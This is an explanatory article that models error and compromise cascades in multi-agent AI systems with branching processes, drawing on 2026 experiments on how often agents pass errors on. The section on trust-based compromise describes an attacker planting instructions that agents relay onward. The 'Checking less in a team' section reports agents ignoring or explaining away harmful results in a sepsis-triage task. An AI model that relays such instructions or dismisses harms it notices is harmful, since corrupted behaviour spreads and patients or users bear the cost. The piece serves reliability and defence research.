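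The danger grows when faults travel in both directions. Suppose a main agent accepts a faulty result and uses it in new briefs to its other sub-agents. With q = 0.3 for both results and briefs, one faulty sub-agent causes

0.3 × (1 + 0.3 × (n − 1))

further failures on average in a team of n sub-agents. That is 0.39 with two sub-agents and 0.93 with eight. A main agent that delegates everything at the start and only collects the results doesn't create this second wave.

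### Agents with many suppliers and many dependants

A main agent that collects many results and sends out many briefs has both a high j and a high k. If such agents are common, j and k are correlated, and the simplified formula no longer holds. The full formula can be written as

R = E[j f(j)] + Cov(j f(j), k) / E[k].

The covariance Cov is positive if agents with a high j f(j) also tend to have many dependants. A positive correlation between an agent's number of suppliers and its number of dependants therefore raises R if j f(j) grows with j, which is the same condition under which spreading delegation raises R.

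For example, suppose one agent in ten has 22 suppliers and the others have two each, for an average of four, and the numbers of dependants have the same distribution. If one faulty input is enough and q = 0.3, R is 1.2 when an agent's number of suppliers is independent of its number of dependants. If the agents with 22 suppliers also have 22 dependants, R rises to 3.9 with the same number of links, because the agents most likely to receive a fault can also pass it to the most dependants.

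The effect reverses if agents tolerate 18% faulty input. An agent with 22 suppliers then survives any single fault and doesn't pass it on to its 22 dependants. R is 1.8 when agents' numbers of suppliers and dependants are independent, and 0.9 when the same agents have many of both. A central orchestrator can therefore block single faults or spread them, depending on how it handles its inputs.

### Compromise that spreads through trust

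An attacker can cause a cascade by giving an agent instructions that it then passes on. In *Critical Mass*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Jenkins models this as an epidemic. The model defines a reproduction number for corrupted behaviour spreading through a network of agents that trust one another. Jenkins uses this number to derive the conditions under which one compromised agent brings down the whole system, checks the predictions in simulations and proposes defences inspired by vaccination.

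An epidemic model of this kind normally lets a single contact transmit the infection, so it most likely describes the case in which one faulty input is enough to corrupt an agent. In that case, adding trusted peers raises R at every level of connectivity. The comparison with vaccination also fits this case. If a randomly chosen share v of agents can't be corrupted, R falls to (1 − v)qz, so when R starts at 2.4, 58% of agents must be incorruptible to bring it down to 1.

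*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* distinguishes such an infection, in which the harmful message makes each recipient send it on, from a second kind of spread. In the second kind, a compromised agent writes something false into a shared environment, and agents that work correctly amplify it. Defences that protect individual agents from infection don't stop this, because the agents that amplify the falsehood aren't compromised.

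Trust can also add to other channels of spread. Nagaraj and Lee consider a group of agents in which a compromise spreads through both technical connections and persuasion. The branching number R is the number of contacts times the transmission probability, summed over the two channels. With two technical contacts at 0.3 and six persuasive ones at 0.1, each channel contributes 0.6. Neither could sustain a large cascade alone, but together they give R = 1.2. Cutting technical connections may fail to contain an outbreak if the agents can still talk to one another.

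The claim that a single compromised agent can bring down a large system depends on the assumption that one contact is enough to spread the failure. If agents acted on a request only when two independent peers made it, R would stay below 0.37 in a random network with Poisson links, and an attacker would have to compromise many agents at once.

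## How often do errors pass from one AI agent to the next?

Experiments from 2026 suggest that the transmission probability q ranges from about 0.1 to almost 1. It depends heavily on the kind of error and on whether the receiving agent has anything to check the error against.

### Errors in a pipeline

The simplest case is a chain, where every agent after the first receives work from exactly one other agent. Singh and Pawar (2026) built one in *The Hallucination Snowball*, using four agents that analyse company accounts. A researcher agent extracts figures from official filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns these into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent after the first sees only the text written by the agent before it.

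After the first step, a program changed two or three numbers per question, 346 in total. It shifted amounts by 15–40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Singh and Pawar then looked for the wrong numbers at each stage of a pipeline that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no checks between agents:

| Output of | Planted errors still present | As a share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | – |
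| Analyst | 92.2% | 95% |
| Writer | 65.9% | 71% |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 92% |

(The first figure is below 100% because the matching program missed some numbers written in other units.)

The last column gives a rough value of q for each handoff. The analyst passed on nearly everything, as expected, since it had a single source and no way to check it. The biggest drop came at the writer, which had to condense the material and probably removed some errors only by leaving those numbers out. The reviewer's job was to find problems, but it removed only 8% of the errors that reached it. A wrong number that agrees with the text around it creates no inconsistency for a reviewer to find. The true transmission rates may be higher, because a growth rate calculated from a wrong number is still wrong even if the report omits the number itself.

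Singh and Pawar's own headline "escape probabilities" come from another version of the pipeline, in which a program compared the numbers with reference values at every handoff. The program missed 24.6% of errors at the first handoff, 48.3% at the second and 89.3% at the third, which shows that errors become harder to catch as agents rewrite them. The rates at which unchecked agents pass errors on are a different measure, and were highest at the first handoff, where the escape probability is lowest.

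Multiplying the three escape probabilities predicts that 10.6% of errors survive all the checks, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to rounding and number formats, but their detection figures suggest a more general reason, which is that the later checks mostly caught errors the first had already caught. The first check alone caught 75.4% of errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. The other 23.1% escaped every check, more than twice the predicted share, though some of those then dropped out of the text for other reasons. Like this multiplication, a branching process assumes that an error's chance of getting past one agent doesn't depend on whether it got past the previous one. If some errors are hard for every agent to spot, they travel further than the average q implies.

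Agents can detect more errors than they stop. When Singh and Pawar asked four models to flag suspicious claims in the researcher's output, without access to the filings, detection ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. An analyst that checked this well and acted on what it found would have a q between 0.13 and 0.49, instead of 0.95. These detection rates don't account for false alarms, though, and changes of 15–40% are fairly large, so smaller errors would probably be harder to notice.

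### When later agents correct errors

Unlike the financial agents, which had no independent knowledge of the figures, the agents in *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) knew something about their subject. The study ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The main experiment tracked errors the models made by themselves.

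To track them, Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into single claims and scored every claim by comparing it with reference facts and asking a language model to judge it. They then matched the claims in each answer with those in the next:

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| Preserved | 24.7% | 17.9% |
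| Amplified | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Overcorrected | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Transformed | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Overcorrected claims were true until the next agent distorted or removed them, so estimates of q have to exclude them. If only preserved and amplified errors count as passed on, q is about 0.35 at the first handoff and 0.25 at the second. If weakened and transformed errors count too, q is about 0.56 and 0.47. Either way, these agents stopped far more errors than the financial analyst did.

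In the three-agent chains, the average error score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The averages by model and by position are identical to six decimal places, which means that GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. Some of the drop may therefore be due to Llama 3 making fewer unsupported claims rather than to the added agents.

A smaller comparison varied the order of the models, which helps to separate the two effects. Chains ending with Llama 3 had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, while those ending with GPT-5.3 had 0.326 and 0.338. Even the scores for chains ending with GPT-5.3 are about a fifth below the 0.418 that it averaged when it answered first. So revising earlier answers seems to reduce errors, but the choice of the last model matters about as much.

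Correction also slightly lowered factual accuracy in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769, as agents deleted or spoiled true claims. Each such overcorrection is a new error that can spread to later agents.

In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring*, Sakib and Das (2026) had two small models, Phi-3 14B and Gemma-2 9B, answer 266 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, machine learning and networking, then read each other's reasoning and answer again. Together they corrected 51 wrong answers and changed 16 right ones to wrong. Phi-3 gained most in cybersecurity, with 20 corrections and one new error. In networking, Gemma-2 made five corrections and six new errors.

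A third model, Llama 3.2, acted as judge. It read both models' reasoning and chose a final answer, but it didn't reliably resolve their disagreements. It scored 94.8% in cybersecurity, better than either model alone. In networking it scored 88.8%, below the 90.8% Gemma-2 scored alone.

Together with the models' original accuracy, these counts set limits on q. On the 98 networking questions, Phi-3 was wrong 16 times and Gemma-2 nine times, so Phi-3 got between seven and 16 questions wrong that Gemma-2 got right. If the six answers that Gemma-2 changed from right to wrong were all on those questions, Phi-3's errors misled it between 38% and 86% of the time. The same calculation for cybersecurity gives two changed answers out of 16 to 23, or 9% to 13%. The counts are tiny, and Gemma-2 may have changed some right answers on which Phi-3 agreed with it. Still, q seems to have differed severalfold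 between the two subjects for the same pair of models.

*Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026), an audit of communication between agents, is better suited to measuring q because it holds the receiving agent's earlier answer and reasoning fixed and changes only the outside message. The main version instructs the agent to change its answer only if it finds a concrete error in its reasoning or better-supported evidence. Agents in a pipeline usually have to build on what they receive, so they would probably accept more errors than agents given this instruction.

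### One false claim in six frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* tests complete teams of three or four agents, each team built with one of six popular software packages, called frameworks. LangChain and MetaGPT ran as chains. LangGraph and CrewAI ran as stars, where a central agent, the hub, directs the others. AutoGen and CAMEL ran as meshes, where every agent reads every message.

They planted a plausible but outdated piece of project information in one agent at the start and followed it through the team. An agent counted as having adopted the error if its output included or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the claim only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent had adopted the error by the end of every run. In the sixth, LangChain, an average of 89.2% of agents had. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-control agent, but that alone did not reliably stop the spread.

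The paper describes the spread with an equation for sᵢ(t), the chance that agent i has adopted the error by step t. When agents rarely correct themselves, it is approximately

sᵢ(t+1) = sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − Π (1 − β aᵢₘ sₘ(t))],

where the product runs over all other agents m, and aᵢₘ is 1 if agent i reads agent m's messages and 0 otherwise. The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one supplier convinces agent i during this step. The transmission rate β is the chance that a single supplier with the error does so. A second number, the recovery rate δ, describes how quickly agents drop an error they have adopted.

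To test the equation, the researchers first had teams of five agents pass on a meaningless codeword. They tried four arrangements: a star, a one-way chain, a chain with some links running backwards, and a network where everyone read everyone. They then fitted the equation to deliberately planted false claims in the six frameworks, this time with four agents each:

| Framework | Arrangement | Transmission rate β | Recovery rate δ | Final products containing the error |
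|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 0.985 | 0.002 | 96% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 0.593 | 0.000 | 94% |
| LangGraph | Star | 0.470 | 0.000 | 99.7% |
| CrewAI | Star | 0.220 | 0.020 | 42% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 0.363 | 0.002 | 99% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 0.270 | 0.010 | 99.7% |

The fit is coarse. On average, the predicted share of agents with the error was off by about 17 percentage points.

β is the chance of transmission per step, so it can be much lower than q, the chance that an error eventually passes from one agent to the next. The two are nearly the same in LangChain, where each agent acts once, but agents in a mesh read one another's messages repeatedly. At β = 0.363, the chance that a given supplier has passed the error to its dependant is 36% after one step and 1 − 0.637⁵ = 90% after five. That is why the error reached almost every final product in the meshes, despite their modest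 values of β.

The recovery rates are close to zero, so agents almost never dropped the error once they had adopted it. But in the chains of Jamshidi and colleagues, about a third of errors were gone after a single handoff. This is probably because those agents could check claims about photosynthesis against what they already knew, while agents given a claim about a project's own data sources could not.

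Waiting also makes correction harder. When the researchers intervened at step 2, the false claim had contaminated an average of 1.0 rounds of work. By step 6 it had contaminated 3.9 rounds, because other agents had built on it.

How the false claim was presented mattered even more than how the team was arranged. As a plain message, the claim rarely reached the final product. The main exception was MetaGPT on multi-step calculation problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. When the same claim was framed more persuasively, it reached the final product in 77–100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI. The fitted rates therefore describe errors designed to convince. Ordinary mistakes may spread much less, unless they look equally credible.

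### Predicting the spread from single agents

Branching-process estimates rely on the assumption that rates measured at single links can be combined to predict how the whole system behaves. Yu and colleagues tested a version of this assumption by combining their estimates for single agents along each workflow. Each estimate covers both how much of a discrepancy in the suppliers' outputs reaches an agent's input and how much of that then appears in the agent's output.

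The test used three Qwen models and six workflows, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a mesh, on questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The method achieved a rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression, which estimates the final change from the planted error without looking at the steps in between. Knowing how each agent responds and how the agents connect therefore helps predict which errors will spread most.

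The method is much worse at predicting how far errors spread. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.22 to 0.24 on average, hardly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. In a further test across ten subjects, the rank correlation for photosynthesis was fairly high at 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. For DNA, the correlation was 0.93 and the error only 0.02. A good ranking can show which of two workflows is more fragile, but not whether R is 0.8 or 1.2.

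A larger change in the output also doesn't necessarily mean a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy separately and found that a factual error given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. The same error in material that several agents read directly lowered it by 16 to 27 points. For Qwen2.5-14B, the smallest loss they highlight from shared errors was in a feedback loop, where accuracy fell from 34% to 28%, and the largest was in a mesh, where it fell from 38% to 8%.

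The small effect of an error in one agent is encouraging. These two teams answered about 35% of questions correctly, so a loss of 2 to 4 points means the error spoiled roughly one in ten answers that would have been right. This figure covers the whole workflow, including any corrections along the way, so it can't be used as q for a single link.

The discrepancy scores behind the correlations are also open to some doubt, because the language model that assigned them had information about the planted error, although it was instructed not to use that information as evidence. In addition, all the agents came from one family of models.

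### Does transmission fall when an agent has more suppliers?

Spreading delegation lowers R only if f(j) falls faster than 1/j. None of these experiments varied only the number of suppliers, so they offer only indirect evidence of whether it does.

*From Spark to Fire* assumes in its equation that a supplier with the error convinces its dependant at the same rate, β, however many other suppliers the dependant has, so the equation can't show whether the number of suppliers affects that rate. But the paper fits β separately for each framework, and these values can be compared. In the chains, where most agents have one main supplier, β is 0.985 and 0.593. In the meshes, where every agent has three, it is 0.363 and 0.270. Multiplied by three, the mesh values become 1.09 and 0.81, about the same as in the chains. This would mean that f(j) falls roughly like 1/j and that extra suppliers make little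 difference to R.

However, agents in a mesh get repeated chances to adopt the error. After five steps, the chance that one supplier has convinced a given dependant is 90% in AutoGen and 79% in CAMEL. These figures make j f(j) 2.7 and 2.4, more than twice its value in the chains, and extra suppliers raise R considerably. So the same measurements can support either conclusion, depending on how long the agents keep talking.

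The stars are clearer evidence that transmission falls as an agent reads more sources. Each worker takes instructions only from the hub, while the hub reads the output of three workers. An error planted in the hub reached 100% of the team in both frameworks. An error planted in a worker had an infection rate of 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If these figures reflect how often the hub accepted a worker's error, then f(1) is about 1 and f(3) is between 0.10 and 0.16. In that case, j f(j) drops from about 1 to between 0.29 and 0.48, so f(j) falls faster than 1/j.

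But hubs and workers differ in more than their number of suppliers, because the hub gives orders and the workers report back. An agent probably follows a faulty brief more readily than it accepts a faulty result from a subordinate, even if it has only one subordinate. A better test would compare hubs with one, three and ten workers that all do the same job.

Baumann and Starnini came closer to such a test by varying how many accounts a model followed, but sharing a political post is too different from using another agent's results for their experiment to answer the question.

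### Checking less in a team

The number of agents may also affect how carefully each one checks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine on the same job, using five Claude models. The researchers planted no errors and gave no agent a hostile role.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a compromise. The single agent built the whole program. In the team, a manager divided it into eight modules and gave each to a different coder.

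The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Each figure compares averages over roughly 30 runs per setting.

To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the agents' transcripts. They found that agents in teams were less likely to check the safety of the whole system. When these agents noticed a harmful result, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when it happens in groups of people. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that it accounts for a substantial part of the gap.

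These two lapses lower detection and repair, the two factors in Nagaraj and Lee's recoverability. Suppose that being in a team cut the detection rate from the earlier 80% to 60% and the repair rate from 87.5% to 70%. The agent would then stop only 42% of faults, and q would rise from 0.3 to 0.58. With an average of four dependants per agent, R would rise from 1.2 to 2.3 even though the number of links stayed the same.

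If checking gets worse as teams grow, f(j) could even rise with j. The experiment doesn't show this, because it compared only two sizes, one agent and nine. Checking might get worse as soon as two agents divide a job, and no worse after that. The sepsis result also concerns a bad compromise between two goals rather than a false statement passing from one agent to another, so it is evidence about what determines q but not a measurement of it.

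Adding a group chat or having agents review each other's work did not reliably bring the teams back to the level of a single agent. Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program worked better, especially when combined with a written safety specification.

### Rough values of R

If all links are alike and an agent's number of suppliers is unrelated to its number of dependants, R reaches 1 when agents have an average of 1/q dependants:

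| Type of link | q | Dependants per agent at which R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial pipeline without checks | 0.71–0.95 | 1.1–1.4 |
| General-knowledge answers, revised by the next agent | 0.25–0.56 | 1.8–4 |
| Phi-3's reasoning read by Gemma-2, networking | 0.38–0.86 | 1.2–2.7 |
| Phi-3's reasoning read by Gemma-2, cybersecurity | 0.09–0.13 | 8–12 |

These are thresholds for imagined larger networks, not estimates of R in the experiments. In a chain, each agent passes its output to at most one other, so R can't exceed q. An error in the financial pipeline still caused an average of 2.3 further failures out of a possible three, because the chain ended before the error died out. If each agent's output had gone to two others that behaved the same way, R would have been between 1.4 and 1.9.

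For a star, the calculation has to treat errors passing from worker to hub separately from those passing from hub to worker. If the hub accepts a worker's error with probability r and then misleads all the other workers, one faulty worker in a team of n causes rn further failures on average. With three workers, that average is 0.29 in LangGraph and 0.48 in CrewAI. It would exceed 1 with 11 workers in LangGraph and seven in CrewAI if r stayed the same as the team grew, but nobody has measured whether it does.

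*From Spark to Fire* can't provide a meaningful R for the meshes. In one fit to AutoGen without any defence, β is 0.26 and δ is 0.10. An agent would therefore keep the error for about ten steps and, with three readers, convince 0.26 × 3 × 10 = 7.8 other agents, but the team has only three others. The calculation counts attempts to convince agents that have already adopted the error. A branching-process estimate can ignore these repeats in a large network, but not in a team of four. Full spread through such a team shows that q is high over a whole conversation, but not that the error would keep growing among thousands of agents with few links each.

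Planted errors may also be easier or harder to catch than the mistakes agents make on their own, because experimenters choose errors they can trace, such as a changed number or a specific false claim. In *From Spark to Fire*, reframing one false claim raised its success rate from near zero to near 100% in several frameworks. To know R for its own agents, a company would therefore have to measure q with errors from its own logs.

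Most of the models in these experiments are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The agents in the multiple-choice study have 9 and 14 billion parameters, and the unchecked financial pipeline ran on a model from 2025. Newer models know more and can test their work better, which should lower q wherever an answer can be checked. But they are no better at recognising a wrong figure from a single source if they never look at the original. They also may not check more when they work in a team. Mythos Preview, the most capable model that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest on another task.

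## How far can the estimate be trusted for real networks of agents?

The branching estimate assumes many agents, few short loops, faults that pass along each link independently, and links that stay fixed during the cascade. Most agent systems break at least one of these assumptions. Loops often make the estimate only slightly less accurate, but when every agent is vulnerable to the same errors, the average R can be nearly useless.

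### Small teams

In a very large network, R = 1 separates cascades that always die out from those that can keep growing, but in a small network the threshold is less sharp. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulated a false claim spreading among 32 agents, which could reject the claim or correct it later. They ran each setting 500 times and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents had asserted or passed on the claim.

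| R | Outbreaks among 32 agents | Branching process reaching seven failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 4.6% | 9% |
| 1.20 | 19.6% | 30% |
| 1.28 | 26.6% | 33% |
| 2.40 | 58.4% | 59% |

The last column is a calculation added here for comparison. It assumes one seed and a geometric offspring distribution. The distribution is geometric because agents in this model spread the claim for a random length of time.

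The outbreak rate rises gradually, with no jump at R = 1. Near that threshold, the branching process overestimates the rate because some messages go to agents that have already received the claim. At R = 2.4 the estimate agrees with the outbreak rate, probably because the cascades that stop do so after one or two failures, before two branches can reach the same agent.

In smaller teams, a cascade can run out of agents after a single generation. Niu and colleagues gave 36 invented two-choice tasks to six copies of the model grok-4.3 and tracked how one agent's error spread. The error directly misled an average of 0.67 other agents when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 with four neighbours, and 1.67 with five, which made the team fully connected. In a large random network with R = 1.67, a large cascade would reach 68% of agents. But when the researchers let the cascade continue until it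 stopped on 12 of the tasks, the error in the fully connected team reached only a third of the other five agents, or 1.67 agents, the same number as in the first generation alone.

In the same test, extra suppliers did not appear to dilute a fault. The share of exposed neighbours that adopted the error stayed at one third, whether agents had two, four or five neighbours. This supports the response function in which one faulty input is enough, although the evidence comes from one model and a few dozen tasks.

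### Shared context and other loops

The agents in many teams all share one conversation, as they did in the AutoGen and CAMEL teams in *From Spark to Fire*. Any three agents in such a team form a loop, so the network is nothing like a tree.

However, loops alone don't ruin the estimate in large networks. Melnik and colleagues compared tree-based predictions with simulations in which each link worked with a fixed probability, comparable to q. They measured clustering, the share of a node's pairs of neighbours that are themselves linked. They also measured the average distance between nodes and subtracted the average distance in a randomly rewired version of the same network. The table divides this excess distance by the average number of links per node.

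| Network | Clustering | Excess distance ÷ links per node | Tree-based prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, University of Oklahoma | 0.23 | below 0.03 | accurate |
| Internet | 0.21 | 0.03 | accurate |
| Users of the encryption program PGP | 0.27 | 0.45 | poor |
| Power grid, western United States | 0.08 | 3.9 | poor |

The power grid has the least clustering of the four and by far the largest excess distance. Across all the networks tested, clustering explained about 9% of the variation in the prediction error, and excess distance explained 94%. The paper's rule of thumb is to trust the theory if the excess distance is below a tenth of the average number of links. The pattern also held for Watts's threshold model.

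These networks had two-way links, so applying the rule to agents is an inference. The rule suggests that the estimate would work for a large platform where agents call others across many teams, but would do badly for a long production line of close-knit teams that each deal only with the next. In such a line, a fault can reach a distant team only by passing through every team in between.

Estimates are generally more accurate when they use the exact links instead of just the number of links per node, according to *Network cloning unfolds the effect of clustering on dynamical processes* (2014), but even then they are not exact on networks with short loops. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) instead treats a shared context as one link that joins a whole group, and its equations closely matched simulations of 200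 agents. This shows that the mathematics can handle groups, but not that real agents behave like the simulated ones.

### Errors that fool every agent

A branching process decides separately at each link whether a fault gets through. But an average q of 0.3 can arise in two very different ways. Every error might have a 30% chance of fooling each agent, independently. Or 30% of errors might fool every agent that reads them, and the rest fool nobody. In a large random network with Poisson links, the consequences are:

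| Average number of dependants | R | Independent transmission | 30% of errors fool everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | No large cascades | 24% of seeds start one, which reaches 80% of agents |
| 4 | 1.2 | 31% of seeds start one, which reaches 31% of agents | 29% of seeds start one, which reaches 98% of agents |

In the first row, R is 2 for some errors and 0 for others, which averages to 0.6. A company that calculated only the average would think itself safe, although almost a quarter of its errors could bring down most of its agents.

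Real errors are probably somewhere in between, as the overlapping checks in Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline suggest. It is therefore better to measure q and calculate R separately for each kind of error. If one common kind has an R well above 1, errors of that kind can cascade even when the average R is low.

Retries also change q, so q has to describe the whole exchange between two agents rather than a single message. Suppose a main agent sends faulty work back to the sub-agent, but each check misses 30% of faults. If the sub-agent repeats its mistake every time because its brief was wrong, and the checks are independent, the fault gets through within three attempts with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 66%, and within five with probability 83%. If the sub-agent usually corrects its work on the second try, retries lower q instead.

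### The largest eigenvalue

*From Spark to Fire* proposes a test that needs no random network, because it uses the actual links. They form a matrix A, with a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 everywhere else. While few agents have adopted an error, the paper's equation for the spread is approximately

s(t+1) = (1 − δ) s(t) + βA s(t),

where s(t) lists each agent's chance of holding the error at step t, β is the transmission rate and δ is the recovery rate. Over many steps, the chances grow by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ per step, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of A. The error therefore grows at first if

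βρ > δ.

The eigenvalue measures how fast the number of routes through the network grows with their length, as *Epidemics models in Networks* (2025) explains. A route may visit the same agent more than once. If every agent has k two-way links, each extra step multiplies the number of routes by k, so ρ = k. In a star with m workers, a route has m choices at the hub but only one at a worker. The number of routes therefore grows by a factor of m every two steps, so ρ = √m.

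For teams of four, ρ is 3 in a mesh and 1.73 in a star. In one LangGraph star without defences, β was 0.42 and δ was 0.08, so βρ was 0.73, far above δ, and the error reached 80% of agents. In an AutoGen mesh, βρ was 0.78 and δ was 0.10, and the error reached 76% of agents.

*Contagion Networks* (2026) gives the eigenvalue some further support. It measured how strongly three DeepSeek agents influenced one another and found an eigenvalue of 1.39, which predicts growth. The influence grew when all three evaluated one another's answers but faded when they were arranged in a chain. However, the effects were small, and the agents spread a preference for certain kinds of answer rather than an error.

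The criterion doesn't reliably predict how far an error will spread. Two agents that read each other have ρ = 1, so they meet it whenever β exceeds δ, but the cascade can't include more than two agents. The criterion is also a poor way to compare teams. None of the recovery rates fitted to the six frameworks exceeded 0.10, so almost any team with a loop meets it. *From Spark to Fire* describes the criterion as a "theoretical heuristic", partly because the criterion treats β and δ as constant throughout the task.

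### Hubs

A network with a dominant hub may have no threshold. For example, suppose an orchestrator has 100 workers, and each failed agent has one chance, with probability q, to bring down each of its neighbours. The threshold would then be at qρ = 1, which is q = 0.1 because ρ is 10.

| q | qρ | Average cascade if a worker fails first | Average cascade if the orchestrator fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
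| 0.09 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 10 |
| 0.11 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 12 |

There is no abrupt change as qρ passes 1. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* reaches the same conclusion for stars in general, finding that the final size of an outbreak rises almost in proportion to the infection rate. The outcome depends on whether the hub fails, so a single average for the whole system is of little use.

### Links created during the task

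The estimate also assumes that the links exist before the first failure. In AutoGen's group chats, the next speaker depends on the conversation so far, and LangGraph's supervisor chooses a worker based on the task's current state. An error can therefore affect which agents act next. Burkholz and Schweitzer's method can follow work that a failed node passes to its neighbours, but not work that the system reroutes along the shortest remaining paths.

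*Epidemic Threshold of an SIS Model in Dynamic Switching Networks* (2015) extends the eigenvalue test to networks that switch between several sets of links. Checking each set separately is enough if all links run both ways, but not if some run only one way. Suppose agent A briefs agent B in one step, and B reports to A in the next. Neither step contains a loop, but together they form one. With β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, an error would eventually fade by 10% per step if only one of these links were used. If the two alternate, the error initially grows by about 18% per step. The test therefore has to use the joint spectral radius, which is the fastest long-run growth rate that any sequence of the link sets can produce.

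### Workflows without loops

The eigenvalue test fails when work flows in only one direction. Without loops, every route ends after a limited number of steps, so ρ = 0 and the criterion βρ > δ can never hold, however contagious the error is. *How directed is a directed network?* (2020) notes that ρ = 0 for networks in which every link leads from one layer to the next.

Yet errors can cross the whole workflow even when its largest eigenvalue is zero, as it is for a one-way chain. *From Spark to Fire* passed a codeword down such a chain of five agents, and the codeword reached 92% of them.

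Li, Wang and Van Mieghem (2013), in *Epidemic threshold in directed networks*, found that the largest eigenvalue falls as more of a network's links become one-way. That makes it harder for an infection to persist, but *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) points out that in strongly directed networks, a process can still reach most of the system before it disappears. The eigenvalue shows whether an error can keep circulating, which matters little for a task that ends after one pass.

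A delegation tree is a good example. Suppose every agent above the bottom level briefs three sub-agents, there are four levels below the root, and a bad brief makes each recipient fail with probability q = 0.5. If the root fails first, each level has on average 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 times as many failures as the one above:

1 + 1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴ ≈ 13.2.

| Sub-agents per agent | Agents in total | Average failures, root included | Share of all agents |
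|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 121 | 13.2 | 10.9% |
| 6 | 1,555 | 121 | 7.8% |

Doubling the number of sub-agents multiplies the average number of failures by nine, while the share of agents that fail goes down. A company that pays for each wrong result would prefer the narrower tree, but one that cares more about what share of its system keeps working might prefer the wider one.

Cascade sizes also vary widely around the averages. In the narrower tree, their standard deviation is 9.4, with one bad brief in eight misleading nobody and 78% reaching the bottom level.

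The formula of Amini and colleagues gives R = 0.49 for this tree, because two thirds of the links lead to agents at the bottom, which have no dependants. This implies an average of 1.97 failures per cascade when a random agent fails first. The exact average is 1.89, so the estimate works well even for 121 agents. It doesn't apply when the root fails first, because it assumes that the first agent to fail is chosen at random.

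Faults that travel upward behave differently because each agent has only one caller. If an agent at the bottom returns a faulty result and q is again 0.5, the average cascade has

1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 ≈ 1.9

failures and can't exceed five, however many sub-agents each agent has. The fault reaches the root one time in sixteen. The wider tree has 1,296 agents at the bottom instead of 81, though, so it has far more places where such a fault can start.

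If errors can travel both up and down every link of the narrower tree, its largest eigenvalue rises from 0 to 3, and the criterion holds whenever β is more than a third of δ. Turning results into new briefs can therefore let errors circulate in a system where they would otherwise have to die out, even if no agents are added.

### Several stages in a row

Many organisations would combine the two patterns, with agents that exchange messages inside a department and pass finished work on to the next department. *Directed Cascades Generate New Critical Universality Classes* (Sornette, Lippiello and Petrillo, 2026) analyses branching processes with this structure and applies the results to earthquakes, where one type of quake can trigger another. Applying the results to agents is an inference, and it requires departments large enough for a branching process to describe.

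Suppose each failure causes an average of 0.8 further failures in its own department and 0.5 in the next. A cascade then averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 failures within the first department. Those five start an average of 2.5 cascades in the second department, which add 12.5 failures there and lead to 31.25 in a third.

| Departments in a row | Largest eigenvalue | Average cascade size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 5 |
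| 2 | 0.8 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 48.75 |

The cascade becomes almost ten times larger while the eigenvalue stays the same. One-way links between departments don't affect the threshold, because no failure can return to the department it came from. In such a system, each department has its own internal branching number λ, and the average cascade size is a sum over all routes between departments. Each route contributes the product of the averages for its one-way links, divided by 1 − λ for every department it visits.

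If every department is at its own threshold (λ = 1), the distribution of cascade sizes changes too. In a single department, the chance of a cascade larger than n is proportional to n^(−1/2), which corresponds to the usual size exponent of 3/2. With two departments, every failure in the first starts a cascade in the second. If the first has S failures, the total size of the cascades they start is typically of order S², so a total of n requires only about √n failures in the first department. The chance of this is proportional to (√n)^(−1/2) = n^(−1/4), which gives a size exponent of 5/4. The same argument gives 9/8 for three departments.

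A lower exponent makes very large cascades more common. Cascades a hundred times larger are ten times rarer with one stage, about three times rarer with two, and less than twice as rare with three.

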